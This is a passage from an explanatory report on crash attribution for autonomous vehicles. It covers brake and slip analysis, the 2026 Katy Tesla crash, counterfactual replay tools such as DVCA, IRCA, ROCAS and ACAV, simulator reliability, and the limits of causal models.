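The investigator has to find out which of the two limits the car had reached, and wheel slip shows this. It compares the speed of the car with the speed at which the surface of the tyre is turning:

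slip = (car speed − tyre speed) / car speed

Slip runs from 0 for a freely rolling wheel to 1 for a locked one. A tyre has to slip a little to produce any braking force. On most surfaces, the force peaks at a slip of around 0.1 to 0.2 and then declines. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the surface of the tyre is turning at 14.7 m/s, the slip is 0.02 and the tyre can still produce more braking force. At a tyre speed of 12 m/s, the slip is 0.2 and braking harder would not help. ABS then rapidly releases and reapplies the brakes to stop the wheels from locking.

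| Explanation | Brake pressure | Wheel slip | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak or weak pump | About two-thirds of the expected level | Low | Inactive |
| Worn or overheated pads | As expected | Low | Inactive |
| Too little grip | Rises, then drops as ABS releases the brakes | High | Active |

Brake pressure alone can mislead because ABS reduces it on a wet road to what the tyres can use, so the average may be as low as it would be with a leak. It is safer to check wheel slip first. If slip was low, the brakes were the limiting factor, and the pressure then helps to distinguish a leak from worn pads. If a recorder contains neither measurement, the optional ABS entry is the best substitute, since ABS normally intervenes only when a wheel is close to locking.

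High slip can be the fault of the tyres rather than the road, because the coefficient of friction describes the two together. Bald tyres on a well-kept road can produce the same readings as good tyres on a poor one, so investigators have to measure the tread and test the surface, preferably before the weather changes. A slippery road can also hide a brake fault. If worn brakes could still slow the car at 5 m/s² but the road allowed only 4, the wheels would slip and ABS would intervene, as would happen with sound brakes, and investigators would have to inspect the brakes to find the wear.

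The model can also be at fault when the road was slippery. If it assumed it could brake at 7.5 m/s² when the road allowed only 5, it misjudged the conditions and may have been driving too fast before the pedestrian appeared. An investigator relying on the residual would attribute the whole shortfall in braking to the road, although the developer could have taught the model to slow down in the rain.

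### Two tools for drones

Researchers developed more elaborate versions of this analysis for drones. Feng and colleagues describe two of them, MAYDAY and RVPlayer, and explain why they built a new tool for cars instead of adapting either one.

MAYDAY searches for errors in a drone's control program, using a graph, drawn up in advance, of how the program's controllers depend on one another. In a typical drone, one controller turns an error in position into a target speed, another turns the target speed into a tilt, and a third turns the tilt into motor commands. After a crash, MAYDAY looks for the point at which the drone's state departed from what it should have been, and follows the graph back to the code behind it. Its developers tested it on ten accidents caused by real bugs in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source flight program, and reported that it located the causes with high accuracy.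 Feng and colleagues point out that it narrows the search only to a block of code, not to a particular line or setting.

RVPlayer extracts the combined effect of outside disturbances, such as gusts of wind, from the flight record and applies it to a simulated drone. An investigator can then change something about the drone and see whether it would have survived the same wind. However, the method relies on a single residual, which can combine the effects of wind and faults in the drone. If part of the unexplained motion came from a weak motor, a replay that treats all of it as wind will reproduce the crash accurately but give the wrong reason for it.

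Neither tool can be applied directly to cars with learned perception. MAYDAY depends on expert knowledge of how a controller's variables are related, and Feng and colleagues note that it does not cover perception, prediction or planning. Nobody writes down such relations for a neural network, where almost every output depends on a very large number of learned weights, so tracing an error backwards leads to most of the network rather than to a faulty block. RVPlayer works because wind acts on a drone as a force, which can be extracted from the record and added to a simulation. A pedestrian affects a car mainly through its cameras and other sensors, long before any contact, and the car has to anticipate what the pedestrian will do, so the record contains no such force to reapply.

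These objections apply to the car's decision-making software. Once the software has issued a braking command, the rest is ordinary mechanics. An investigator can check the brakes using a residual, the difference between their measured and predicted response, without knowing how the network works.

### Katy, 2026

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crossed a junction at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. According to court documents described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), the driver, who was delivering food, told investigators that the car had been in self-driving mode and that he had "passed out". Within days, Tesla's head of AI wrote in a social media post, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the driver had overridden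 the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, that the car had reached 73 mph (117 km/h), and that the pedal was still down after the crash.

The NTSB's preliminary report of July 15, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), includes data from the car showing that the driver had pressed the accelerator to 100% and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The weather was clear and the road was dry. According to court documents, nobody pressed the brake and investigators found no mechanical fault. So neither the brakes nor the road seems to explain the crash, and the dispute is about the command and who gave it.

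The driver and Tesla may both be right about the software. The NTSB reported that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and had also overridden it. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* explains that a driver who presses the accelerator takes over the speed while the software keeps steering. According to Electrek's summary of the criminal complaint, the driver first pressed the pedal near a stop sign, which carried the car through the junction. Seconds later the software signalled and began a left turn, but the driver pressed the pedal again and the car went straight on. He then held the pedal to the floor for about six seconds. An arrest affidavit reported by the technology site TechSpot also describes several presses in the neighbourhood. These are prosecutors' allegations that no court has tested.

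The pedal readings fit the car's motion. If the car was doing 20 mph when the pedal reached the floor, for example, it needed an average acceleration of about 4 m/s² to reach 73 mph in six seconds, which a Model 3 can manage. The motors apparently did what the pedal signal called for, with no large discrepancy to explain. But this comparison starts from the pedal signal, so it cannot show that the signal itself was correct.

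There are good reasons to trust the pedal signal. According to NHTSA's 2021 petition denial, each pedal in the Teslas under review had two independent sensors, and a separate processor checked both and cut the power if they disagreed. The agency examined data from 118 crashes, nearly all of which involved complaints of sudden acceleration, and found none in which the car had accelerated without a signal from the pedal. In 97% of the sudden-acceleration crashes, the pedal had reached at least 85% of its travel, and in 90% there was no braking. The agency concluded that drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake.

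That evidence is weaker against a fault in the signal itself. Tesla's log and its event data recorder both receive the pedal reading from the car's drive unit, so they are not independent measurements. In 2023 NHTSA opened a petition that blames sudden acceleration on high electrical demands in the cars' 12-volt system. According to EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition, Finds No Evidence of a Defect* (2026), the theory is that voltage spikes create false accelerator inputs, and the agency had not yet decided that petition as of March 2026. If the theory were correct, the log and the recorder would contain the same false reading, so NHTSA's analysis of the 118 crashes, which relied on those readings, could not disprove it.

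But nothing published about Katy supports an electrical fault. The false signal would have had to last about six seconds and, by Tesla's account, continue after the crash. We would also expect a conscious driver in a runaway car to try the brake, and this driver did not. Explaining the crash by an electrical fault would therefore probably require a second unlikely event, such as the driver losing consciousness at the same moment.

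Even a perfect pedal record cannot show why the driver pressed down. Prosecutors argue that he overrode the software's speed on purpose, citing internet searches in which he complained that it was too timid. The searches make it plausible that he pressed the pedal to hurry the car, but they do not explain why he kept it on the floor as he approached a house. Electrek's writer thinks he panicked and hit the wrong pedal, but six seconds is a long time to do that. In almost all the crashes that NHTSA reviewed in 2021, the car hit something within three seconds of the start of the sudden acceleration. Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke, heart attack, alcohol or drugs, which makes the driver's own account less likely, although a simple faint can leave no trace.

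Other records might narrow the choice. Video of the driver's face could show whether he was awake. According to the court documents, the steering wheel turned to the right, and a measurement of the force on it could indicate whether a hand turned it. The shape of the pedal trace might also help, since a sudden stamp suggests panic more than a steady push does.

The Associated Press report *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) went further than the NTSB had. The agency wrote that every aspect of the crash remained under investigation, and it has not yet issued a probable cause. NHTSA is conducting a separate investigation. The pedal data are strong evidence that the software did not command the acceleration, but they don't establish whether Tesla should have let the driver accelerate to 73 mph on a residential street while its software was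 still engaged, or whether this arrangement encouraged him to keep a foot over the accelerator. NHTSA has rejected a similar but broader claim, made in a petition, that the controls in Teslas make drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal.

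## What does a replay with one part changed show?

In a counterfactual replay, investigators run a reconstructed incident again with one thing changed to find out what would have happened. They need the replay because a recording contains only what did happen. The pedal data from Katy, for example, cannot show whether the woman in the house would have lived if the car had refused to exceed the speed limit. Volvo ran a replay of the Tempe crash when it simulated its own emergency braking, and Anthropic ran replays when it restarted its models partway through recorded incidents and edited the evidence they saw.

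A replay has three steps. First, investigators infer the conditions the record does not contain directly, such as the grip of the road or the state of the brakes. Next, they change one thing and leave everything else as it was. Then they run the incident forward and compare the result with the real one. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory behind this method, calls these steps abduction, action and prediction.

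A mistake in the first step can spoil the other two. If investigators blame a car's poor braking on weak brakes when the real cause was a wet road, repairing the brakes in the replay will shorten the stopping distance, even though the same repair would have changed nothing in the actual incident.

### The car, the van and the pedestrian again

In the example of the car and the van, assume that inspectors have found weak brakes and a good, dry road. If a car cannot stop in time, its speed when it reaches the pedestrian is

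impact speed = √(speed² − 2 × deceleration × distance left for braking)

At 15 m/s, the car covered 15 of the 28 m during the model's 1.0-second reaction, which left 13 m for braking at 5 m/s². The impact speed was therefore √(225 − 130), or about 9.7 m/s. Investigators can repeat the calculation, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Pedestrian visible at | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
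| None | 28 m | 37.5 m | Hits at 9.7 m/s (35 km/h) |
| Model reacts in 0.5 seconds | 28 m | 30 m | Hits at 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) |
| Brakes slow the car by 7.5 m/s² | 28 m | 30 m | Hits at 5.5 m/s (20 km/h) |
| No van | 40 m | 37.5 m | Stops 2.5 m short |

Only the van made a difference to whether there was a collision. Neither fault passes the but-for test, because each was enough for a collision without the other. But correcting either fault reduces the speed at which the car hit the pedestrian by more than 40%, which could easily be the difference between a serious injury and a minor one.

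The two corrections give the same stopping distance but different impact speeds. In both replays the car reaches the pedestrian 2 m before it would have stopped. The car with good brakes is going a little faster at that point, because it can lose more speed in 2 m than the car with weak brakes can.

The answer also depends on how large a change the investigator makes. Removing the van gives the car another 12 m. If the van had stood elsewhere, so that the pedestrian was visible at 35 m, the car would still have hit her at 5 m/s. The faults look harmless only because the replay corrects the model's reaction time to 0.5 seconds and the braking to 7.5 m/s². A model that reacted in 0.36 seconds would have stopped the car even with the weak brakes, and brakes that managed 8.7 m/s² would have stopped it even with the slow model. The choice of what counts as a correct model or a sound brake therefore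 partly determines the result.

### Replacing one component

Engineers can use the same method inside the software. Wan and colleagues built a tool called DVCA (driving violation cause analysis) to find which component of a modular system caused a simulated car to crash, break a traffic rule or fail to reach its destination.

Wan and colleagues explain why simply deleting a suspicious message and running the test again does not work. Although a simulated street still works after a van is removed, removing a message from perception leaves the prediction component without its input, so the software breaks down for a new reason.

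DVCA instead replaces the message with the one a perfect component would have sent. The simulator has the true position and future path of every object, so it can supply ideal outputs for perception, prediction and localisation (the car's estimate of its own position). For control, it skips the commands and moves the car exactly along the planned path. It cannot supply an ideal plan, because no known planning algorithm is guaranteed to find the best plan in the time available.

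DVCA therefore tests planning by making every other component ideal. If the car still breaks a rule, DVCA attributes the violation to planning. If the violation disappears, DVCA rules out planning and makes the other components ideal one at a time until it finds one whose replacement prevents the violation.

DVCA then looks for a single message to show the developer. For most components, it picks the last message at which switching to correct output would still have prevented the violation, and finds it by repeatedly halving the stretch of recording to search. For planning, it picks the first message that breaks a driving rule. The criteria differ because perception can be poor at long range and still recover in time, while a planner already too close to an obstacle may have no safe option left. Two runs of the same scenario never match exactly, so DVCA treats messages as equivalent if the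 car had nearly the same position, speed and acceleration when it sent them.

Wan and colleagues tested DVCA on Baidu's Apollo software. It identified the right component and the right message for all eight real bugs. But seven of the eight were in planning, so answering "planning" every time would have identified the right component in seven cases. The faults that the researchers added are a better test because they were spread over five components. DVCA always found the right component for these faults. It also found the right message every time except in control, where it succeeded in 80% of cases and missed the remaining one by less than a second. An analysis took 2 to 21 minutes, compared with half a day or a day for an experienced researcher.

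Each of these tests contained one fault. With two faults, DVCA can fail to identify either. Suppose the model's slow reaction in the example comes from its perception component. When DVCA makes everything except planning ideal, the car stops in 22.5 m, so DVCA rules out planning. When it corrects perception alone, the car still hits the pedestrian at 4.5 m/s. Correcting control alone also bypasses the weak brakes, because the simulator moves the car along its plan, but the car still hits her at 5.5 m/s. Correcting prediction or localisation makes no difference, so DVCA finishes without naming any component.

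### Several faults at once

One remedy is to change more than one thing in the same replay. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing groups of AI agents that work together, does this for an incident where two agents contributed redundantly to the harm. The harm still occurs if the auditor changes one agent's message and keeps the other's as logged, but not if the auditor changes both. The method reruns the agents' text with the recorded random seeds and simulates the physical part many times from a saved state, so it gives a probability of harm instead of a yes or no.

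Testing every combination soon takes many replays, particularly in perception systems that combine several sensors. In Autoware, another open-source driving program, ten modules may contribute to a single list of objects, and some of them work in parallel. One real bug made Autoware miss a cyclist next to a car, although either of two parallel branches could have reported the cyclist. In one branch, a neural network working on the lidar data failed to detect the cyclist because the cyclist's points overlapped with the car's. In the other, a module that groups nearby points merged the cyclist and the car into one object.

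Wang, Zhou and colleagues presented IRCA, a tool for such cases, at a security conference in 2025 in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*. Like DVCA, it replaces a module's output with a correct one and checks whether the failure disappears. It starts where branches meet, corrects the shortest branch and discards whatever proves irrelevant. It then splits the remaining chain of modules in two and keeps searching both halves, even after it finds a fault.

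The researchers compared the tools by F1, a score that is high only if a tool flags most of the faulty modules and few working ones. On real Autoware faults, IRCA scored 95.39% and DVCA 67.16%. When the researchers added several faults at once, the scores were 88.59% and 57.34%. DVCA flagged only 43% of the faulty modules in those tests because it stops searching once it has an answer. With one added fault, it did nearly as well as IRCA. The comparison is a little unfair to DVCA, whose designers built it to choose between whole components rather than the modules inside one, but it confirms that a search for a single faulty module tends to miss the others.

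Several separate chains of faults can lead to the same failure, and IRCA's headline scores compare its answer with whichever chain it matches best. When the researchers required it to find the modules in every chain, its score fell from about 97% to 78% for the system with cameras and lidar, and from 90% to 67% for the default lidar system. The higher scores are relevant to an engineer who needs one repair that works, and the lower scores to a court or insurer that wants to know which suppliers delivered faulty modules. Wang and colleagues also leave open the case of faults that cause a failure only in combination, having found none among the real Autoware bugs.

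They also tested the method outside the simulator, on a car driving itself around a small community. The car failed to detect a pedestrian about 13 m ahead who was standing close to a parked car. When they replaced the output of the module that groups lidar points, the system detected the pedestrian. The car also missed a traffic cone 10 m ahead, and in that case they had to correct two modules. These are only two incidents, but they show that a replay of perception can work with real sensor data when a person on the scene can say what was really there.

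### A red truck and a threshold

ROCAS, a tool by Feng and colleagues, starts by changing the surroundings, which DVCA and IRCA leave unchanged. It rebuilds an accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and nearby objects, then searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the accident. It can move another vehicle, alter its speed or colour, remove a building or change the weather. Feng and colleagues use the term "triggering entity" for the object that has to change.

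This search also produces a second run, almost identical to the first but without an accident. ROCAS compares the messages in the two runs to find the module whose output diverged first. It then restores the original surroundings and looks for the smallest change to that module's settings that prevents the accident. The car has to drive as it originally did until just before the accident, because otherwise a setting that kept it parked would count as a solution.

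ROCAS ran both searches on the simulated car that stopped in a roundabout because of a red truck. An open-source system called LAV was driving the car. The car drove through the roundabout when ROCAS removed the truck and left the settings alone, and also when it put the truck back and raised the probability threshold for braking from 0.1 to 0.5. Raising the maximum speed from 35 to 50 km/h made no difference.

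ROCAS therefore identifies two causes of the same stop, one in the environment and one in the software. Both pass the but-for test, and the replay gives no basis for ranking them. Most people would choose the threshold because they assume, independently of the replay, that red trucks are a normal part of traffic and a car should be able to cope with them.

Choosing between blaming the software's setting and blaming the other vehicle is not always so easy. In the second-largest group of accidents, Apollo mistook a slowly moving car for a stationary one and hit it. In the published example, the other car was moving at 0.98 m/s, and Apollo treated anything slower than 0.99 m/s as stationary. ROCAS could prevent the collision by speeding the other car up to 1.2 m/s or by lowering the setting to 0.5 m/s. Drivers may creep through a junction, so the setting again looks like the better answer. In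 another type of accident, Apollo failed to avoid a large truck that was skidding on a wet road. ROCAS could prevent that collision by turning the truck ten degrees or by increasing a safety margin from 0.1 to 1.0. Many people would hold the truck mainly responsible for this accident, but ROCAS's output has the same form in both cases.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types. It found a triggering entity for every type, but in at least seven of them the entity was the thing the car had hit, and moving that thing will nearly always prevent a collision. The result therefore does little to show whether the environment was unusual or at fault.

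ROCAS found a setting for ten of the twelve types, which cover 137 of the accidents. In the other two, vehicles hit Apollo from the side or from behind, or LAV had no drivable route to its destination and strayed into kerbs or vegetation. Feng and colleagues explain that the software lacked any feature for either situation, so there was no setting to change. A missing feature can be a serious design fault, but for such an accident ROCAS identifies only the object outside the car.

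A setting that prevents one accident may cause others. The researchers checked for this by running 200 slightly altered versions of the original scenarios, and the new settings did better than the old ones. But this test can miss failures in situations unlike the original accidents. In another LAV case, where the car stopped for a traffic light that did not apply to it, ROCAS raised the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. At that level the car might well drive through a real red light, and small variations on the mistaken stop would probably not reveal this.

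ROCAS is slower than DVCA. Apollo has 1,114 settings. Comparing messages reduces the number to search by about 86%, but the search still takes 1.7 hours on average. Without that reduction, the search found nothing in 12 hours.

There is some evidence that DVCA and ROCAS give consistent results. Both research teams used a known problem in which Apollo stops for two stationary obstacles although it has room to pass. Wan and colleagues used DVCA and compared which lines of code had run, which narrowed about 400,000 lines to 53. They traced the problem to a fixed sideways safety margin. In a similar case from the same source, ROCAS found that reducing the same margin from 0.6 to 0.2 let the car through.

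### Diagnosis from the recording alone

All these tools need a simulator that can reproduce the incident, or at least a way to feed corrected data back into the software. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) instead checks the predictions the software made against where the other vehicles went a few seconds later in the recording.

ACAV first discards the parts of the recording unrelated to the accident. For each remaining moment that looks dangerous, it plots the car's planned distance against time as a curve, and draws each other vehicle as a block showing which part of the road it occupies and when. If the curve misses the blocks as the software predicted them but crosses one in its true position, the prediction was wrong. If the prediction was right and the curve crosses a block, the plan was wrong. If the plan was safe but the car did not follow it, ACAV records that the vehicle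 was out of control.

Sun and colleagues tested ACAV on 1,206 accidents they had produced by adding faults to Apollo. ACAV was correct in 96.44% of the accidents with prediction errors and 85.73% of those with planning errors. Many of the misses were accidents in which two or three related errors occurred together. To choose a main cause, the researchers took the error that lasted much longer than the others. This is a rough guide at best, because a brief error at the wrong moment can do more harm than a long one that the car has time to correct.

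ACAV also analysed 110 accidents without added faults and found at least one error in 103 of them. All 103 included a loss of control, because every simulation took place in rain or snow. Finding out which of them the weather caused would require running them again on a dry road. Because ACAV does not replay accidents with one part changed, it can show that an error came before an accident, but not whether the accident would have happened anyway.

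ACAV can also report only five kinds of error, all of which concern the car's predictions, its plans or its failure to follow them. In the example, it would probably report the slow reaction and the weak brakes, but it has no category for the van. *CorrectAD* (2025), a system for improving end-to-end driving networks, uses a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images as well as text, to classify the cause of a collision on video as foreground, background or weather. Those categories may help engineers decide what the network has trouble with, but if used for attribution, they would place every collision in the environment.

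Newer tools use language models to reason about the recording more freely. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one called HINT. It turns the recording into a description of the scene, proposes modules that might be at fault and checks each against the data. It then compares the design documents with the code to find where they differ. In one real case, Apollo failed to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle because a faulty filter had discarded the correct prediction of that vehicle's path. The prediction module has more than 29,000 lines of code, so naming only the module would not have helped a developer much.

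HINT named the right module for eight of nine real Apollo bugs. For seven of the nine, the faulty section of code was among its first five suggestions. Nine bugs are too few for a precise accuracy figure, and the test did not include perception faults. HINT also assumes that one module is mainly responsible, so, like DVCA, it has difficulty with multiple faults. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* applies a similar approach to autonomous heavy vehicles, again without replay. Both tools produce informed guesses quickly, and a replay can then test the best ones.

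### Networks without modules to replace

An end-to-end network may have no separate module to correct or threshold to adjust. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that ROCAS could identify only the triggering entity in such a system. The investigator can still change the surroundings and see how the network's driving changes.

In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) tested PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives a list of nearby objects instead of camera images. They removed one object at a time from more than 80,000 simulated scenes and measured how the planned speed and path changed. They counted an object as relevant if removing it changed the speed by more than 2.0 m/s or moved the path by more than 1.5 m on average. The thresholds are high because shuffling the list can sometimes alter the plan by that much, so a smaller change after a removal might be noise.

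The researchers wanted to know whether investigators could skip the replay and read the answer from the network's attention weights, internal numbers that control how strongly each object feeds into the output. On a straight road with one lane in each direction, the attention-based method with the best detection rate picked out 98.3% of the relevant objects. When two objects mattered, on wider roads or at junctions, it found slightly less than half of them. It also produced many false alarms. Even with a stricter cut-off, when it singled out one object on the simple road, that object was relevant only 28% of the time.

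In one scene at a junction, the planner's attention was on a car directly ahead that was already leaving, but the car that affected its plan was another one crossing its path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suspect that the planner learned this in training by imitating a rule-based driver that adjusts its speed to the vehicle in front. An investigator who relied on attention might therefore blame the wrong object, so removing objects one by one is safer.

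But if investigators can change only the surroundings, they can't find causes anywhere else. If ROCAS would trace a crash to both a truck and a threshold in a modular car, investigators would find only the truck in an end-to-end car, even if the network were just as badly designed. They can correct for this by replacing the whole network with a later version or a simulated human driver and leaving the truck where it was.

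## How far can a replay be trusted?

A replay is reliable only if it behaves like the original incident in the ways that matter. Investigators can start by rerunning the incident with nothing changed. If the simulated drone does not crash roughly as the real one did, the replay cannot show what a better drone would have done. A close match is encouraging but not conclusive, because a simulation with wind in place of the real drone's weak motor can produce the same crash.

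### Simulated sensors

A driving network may respond to details that engineers would think unimportant, and a simulator may render those details badly. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed 14 objects one at a time at the edge of a simulated lane, always leaving about 8 m of free road, and tested several networks three times on each object. One network, TFv6, passed twelve of the objects every time but failed to pass a vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each. Because the room to pass never changed, the network was probably reacting to how the objects looked. If a simulator rendered a real vending machine slightly wrong, the network might stop for it on the street but drive past it in the replay.

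Simulated objects can also move unrealistically. Bulat and colleagues had to reject seven candidates that passed every check before the simulation ran, then tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road once it started.

Neural rendering, which builds the simulated scene from real recordings, gives more realistic images. But Bulat and colleagues consider it too resource-intensive for the many repeated runs their method needs, and there is no settled way to certify that objects in the scene have the right size and position. The images also tend to get worse as the simulated car moves away from the real cameras' path, which usually happens when a replay changes one part.

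Another remedy is to run the incident in two different simulators. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), earlier researchers found that two simulators together predicted failures in a more faithful simulation better than either did alone. Agreement between them is weaker evidence if both share a weakness, such as unrealistic rain. Investigators can avoid simulated images by feeding the real sensor data back into the software, but this works only until the car moves differently than it did in the recording.

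### Runs that do not repeat

Small differences between runs of the same simulation can change the outcome. Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. They kept the same random seed, the number that is supposed to fix all the random choices, but got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2 out of 100. The runs matched exactly until a collision, and then the physics calculations diverged.

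Identical simulator runs can give different results. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky in this way. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) put the share at only 1 to 5%, depending on what counted as a failed test, and discarded those cases. An investigator can't do that when the flaky case is the incident under investigation.

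Some of the variation comes from software timing. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers repeated an identical simulation 30 times and got varying results even without simulated sensor noise. One reason was that the programs in the simulation ran independently, so small differences in computing time changed the outcome.

A single pair of replays can mislead. Suppose the unchanged incident ends in a crash in seven runs out of ten, and in four out of ten with better brakes. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance, and an investigator who ran each version only once might conclude that better brakes prevented the crash, made no difference or even caused it. Bulat and colleagues treat every run as one sample, repeat it and report a range. Attribution needs the same treatment, starting with repeated runs of the unchanged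 incident.

The alternative is a simulator that repeats exactly, although it can still give the same wrong answer every time. Bulat and colleagues found that Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, repeated exactly on their equipment, though they never combined results from different versions of the simulator. The investigator also has to record everything else that could vary. *Language2Drive* (2026) lists what to record when testing driving networks that take spoken-style instructions, including the versions of the data and the network, the random seed and any separate controller.

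### Road users who do not react

The simplest replay moves all the other road users along their recorded paths. This works until the car under investigation behaves differently than it did in the recording, because the recorded drivers and pedestrians cannot respond to the change.

Suppose another car was following the car in the example at the same 15 m/s, with a gap of 20 m. Its driver began to brake one second after the car ahead did, at 7.5 m/s², and so travelled 45 m before stopping. In the real incident this was enough. The first car needed 37.5 m to stop, which left 12.5 m between them. (The pedestrian's effect on the first car's speed is small enough to ignore.)

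Now an investigator corrects both faults, and the first car stops in 22.5 m.

| Replay | First car travels | Following car travels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 37.5 m | 45 m | 12.5 m apart |
| Faults corrected, follower fixed | 22.5 m | 45 m | Follower hits the first car at about 6 m/s |
| Faults corrected, follower reacts | 22.5 m | 37.5 m | 5 m apart |

If the following car repeats its recorded motion, the repair seems to save the pedestrian but cause a rear-end collision. That collision is an artefact of the replay, because the first car now brakes half a second earlier, and a real driver behind it who reacted as before would also have braked half a second earlier.

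Reactive traffic solves this problem by giving each simulated driver a rule, usually a formula that sets acceleration from the gap to the car ahead, the difference in speed and the driver's preferred speed. But the rule is a guess about how a particular person would have reacted. A standard formula produces a fairly attentive driver, while the real one may have been looking at a phone, and a developer who wants a favorable result for its car can choose to simulate attentive drivers behind it. Pedestrians are harder to model, because someone who hears a car brake may freeze, run or step back. It is sensible to try a range of reactions, as Volvo did with the pedestrian's movements after Tempe, and to report how many change the result.

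Reactive traffic also makes it harder to change only one thing. When Bulat and colleagues tested left turns across oncoming traffic, short gaps between the oncoming cars stretched in congestion, so they judged each run by the gaps that actually occurred. They excluded the tightest spacing because the oncoming cars collided with one another before the tested car arrived.

### Questions that data cannot answer

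Even with a perfect simulator and unlimited tests, some questions about a past incident have no single answer. Suppose tests show that a developer's old software crashes in 40% of encounters of a certain kind and its new software in 20%. If a car with the old software crashed in one such encounter, these rates can't establish whether the new software would have prevented that crash.

Here are two causal models that both fit the tests. Each describes what would happen in 100 encounters.

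| | Causal model A | Causal model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions crash | 20 | 0 |
| Only the old version crashes | 20 | 40 |
| Only the new version crashes | 0 | 20 |
| Neither crashes | 60 | 40 |

Under both causal models, the old version crashes 40 times and the new one 20 times. But the new version would have prevented half of the old version's crashes under model A and all of them under model B. More road tests would not show which model is right, because each encounter happens once, with one version of the software, and the next encounter differs in details that nobody recorded. A simulator can run both versions with the same random numbers, but its designers have already chosen a causal model by deciding how those numbers produce outcomes.

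The tests do set limits. The new software halves the number of crashes, so it must have prevented at least half of the old version's crashes:

lowest possible share prevented = (old crash rate − new crash rate) / old crash rate

The highest possible share here is 100%. To get a single answer, an investigator has to add an assumption, usually monotonicity, which here means that the new software never crashes where the old software would have avoided a crash. Under this assumption, causal model A holds and the answer is 50%. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, call such assumptions plausible but untestable. Monotonicity is easy to accept for stronger brakes but much less safe to assume for a retrained network, which may get worse at some things while getting better at others.

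The problem grows when there are more than two outcomes. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four numbered outcomes, and the table below applies their probabilities to a car.

| Outcome | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian | 25% | 0% |
| Hits the van | 25% | 25% |
| Hits the kerb | 30% | 25% |
| Stops safely | 20% | 50% |

The car had the old software and hit the van. One possible causal model draws a random number between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the outcomes in the order of the table. Because the car hit the van, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, and with the new software, the car would have hit the kerb for any number in that range. If the model instead puts stopping safely before hitting the kerb, the probabilities stay the same, so it fits the test data equally well, but the car would have stopped safely with the new software.

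The first answer seems odd, because the new software makes hitting the kerb less likely and leaves the chance of hitting the van unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. A different outcome can replace the real one only if the change raised its probability by a larger factor than that of the real outcome. They then propose a causal model that meets this condition:

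outcome = the one with the highest value of log(probability) + g

Here g is a random number drawn separately for each outcome from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. To answer the question, an investigator keeps only the sets of random numbers that would have made the car hit the van, then reuses them with the new software's probabilities. In this example, the car hits the van again in about 77% of these replays and stops safely in about 23%.

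These figures depend on the Gumbel assumption, and Oberst and Sontag say that no data can distinguish it from the alternatives. Their own experiment also shows how an incomplete causal model can mislead. They simulated 1,000 hospital patients with sepsis, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the method, and used it to predict how the patients would have fared under a new treatment policy. In about a tenth of the cases, the patient had died and the method predicted that the new policy would probably have saved them. In fact, the new policy was worse than the original one and could stop treatment while a patient's glucose was dangerously low. Oberst and Sontag propose using the method to pick cases for experts to review, which is also a reasonable use for it after a crash.

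Later researchers have tried to avoid choosing one causal model. Haugh and Singal (2023), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models*, search all the causal models that fit the data and report the lowest and highest answers. This range shows how much the answer depends on the choice of model, but it can be too wide to use. In the case of the car that hit the van, the probabilities alone allow any chance from 0 to 100% that the new software would have stopped in time. Better recordings are the best way to narrow the range. If investigators know the grip of the road, the state of the brakes and where the pedestrian was, much less of the outcome is left to chance, and they can use the stopping-distance formula to answer most of the question.

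### What to change in an end-to-end network

An end-to-end network has no module for a tool like DVCA to correct, but there is always a boundary between the network and the actuators. Investigators can replace the network's commands with timely ones, leave the brakes as they were and see whether the car stops. They can also swap in a different network or vary the surroundings in small steps.

Bulat and colleagues tested driving networks in simulation by parking two cars on either side of a road and narrowing the gap between them from 3.64 m to zero in twelve steps. TFv6 usually did not enter gaps narrower than about 2.8 m, and it never drove into one that was too narrow for its car. BridgeDrive drove on at every width, even when the gap was closed, and in one case pushed a parked car 55 m. Replaying one of BridgeDrive's collisions with TFv6 in its place would therefore keep an investigator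 from blaming only the parked cars, but it would not show what is wrong inside BridgeDrive.

Sometimes a comparison points to the training as the source of an error. In another test, a vending machine stuck out into the lane but left enough room to pass. TFv6 and BridgeDrive had been trained on examples of a rule-based program's driving. That program hit the machine in all 36 of its runs, and both networks did the same. They may well have learned the error from the program. To confirm this, someone would have to correct the examples, retrain the networks and run the test again.

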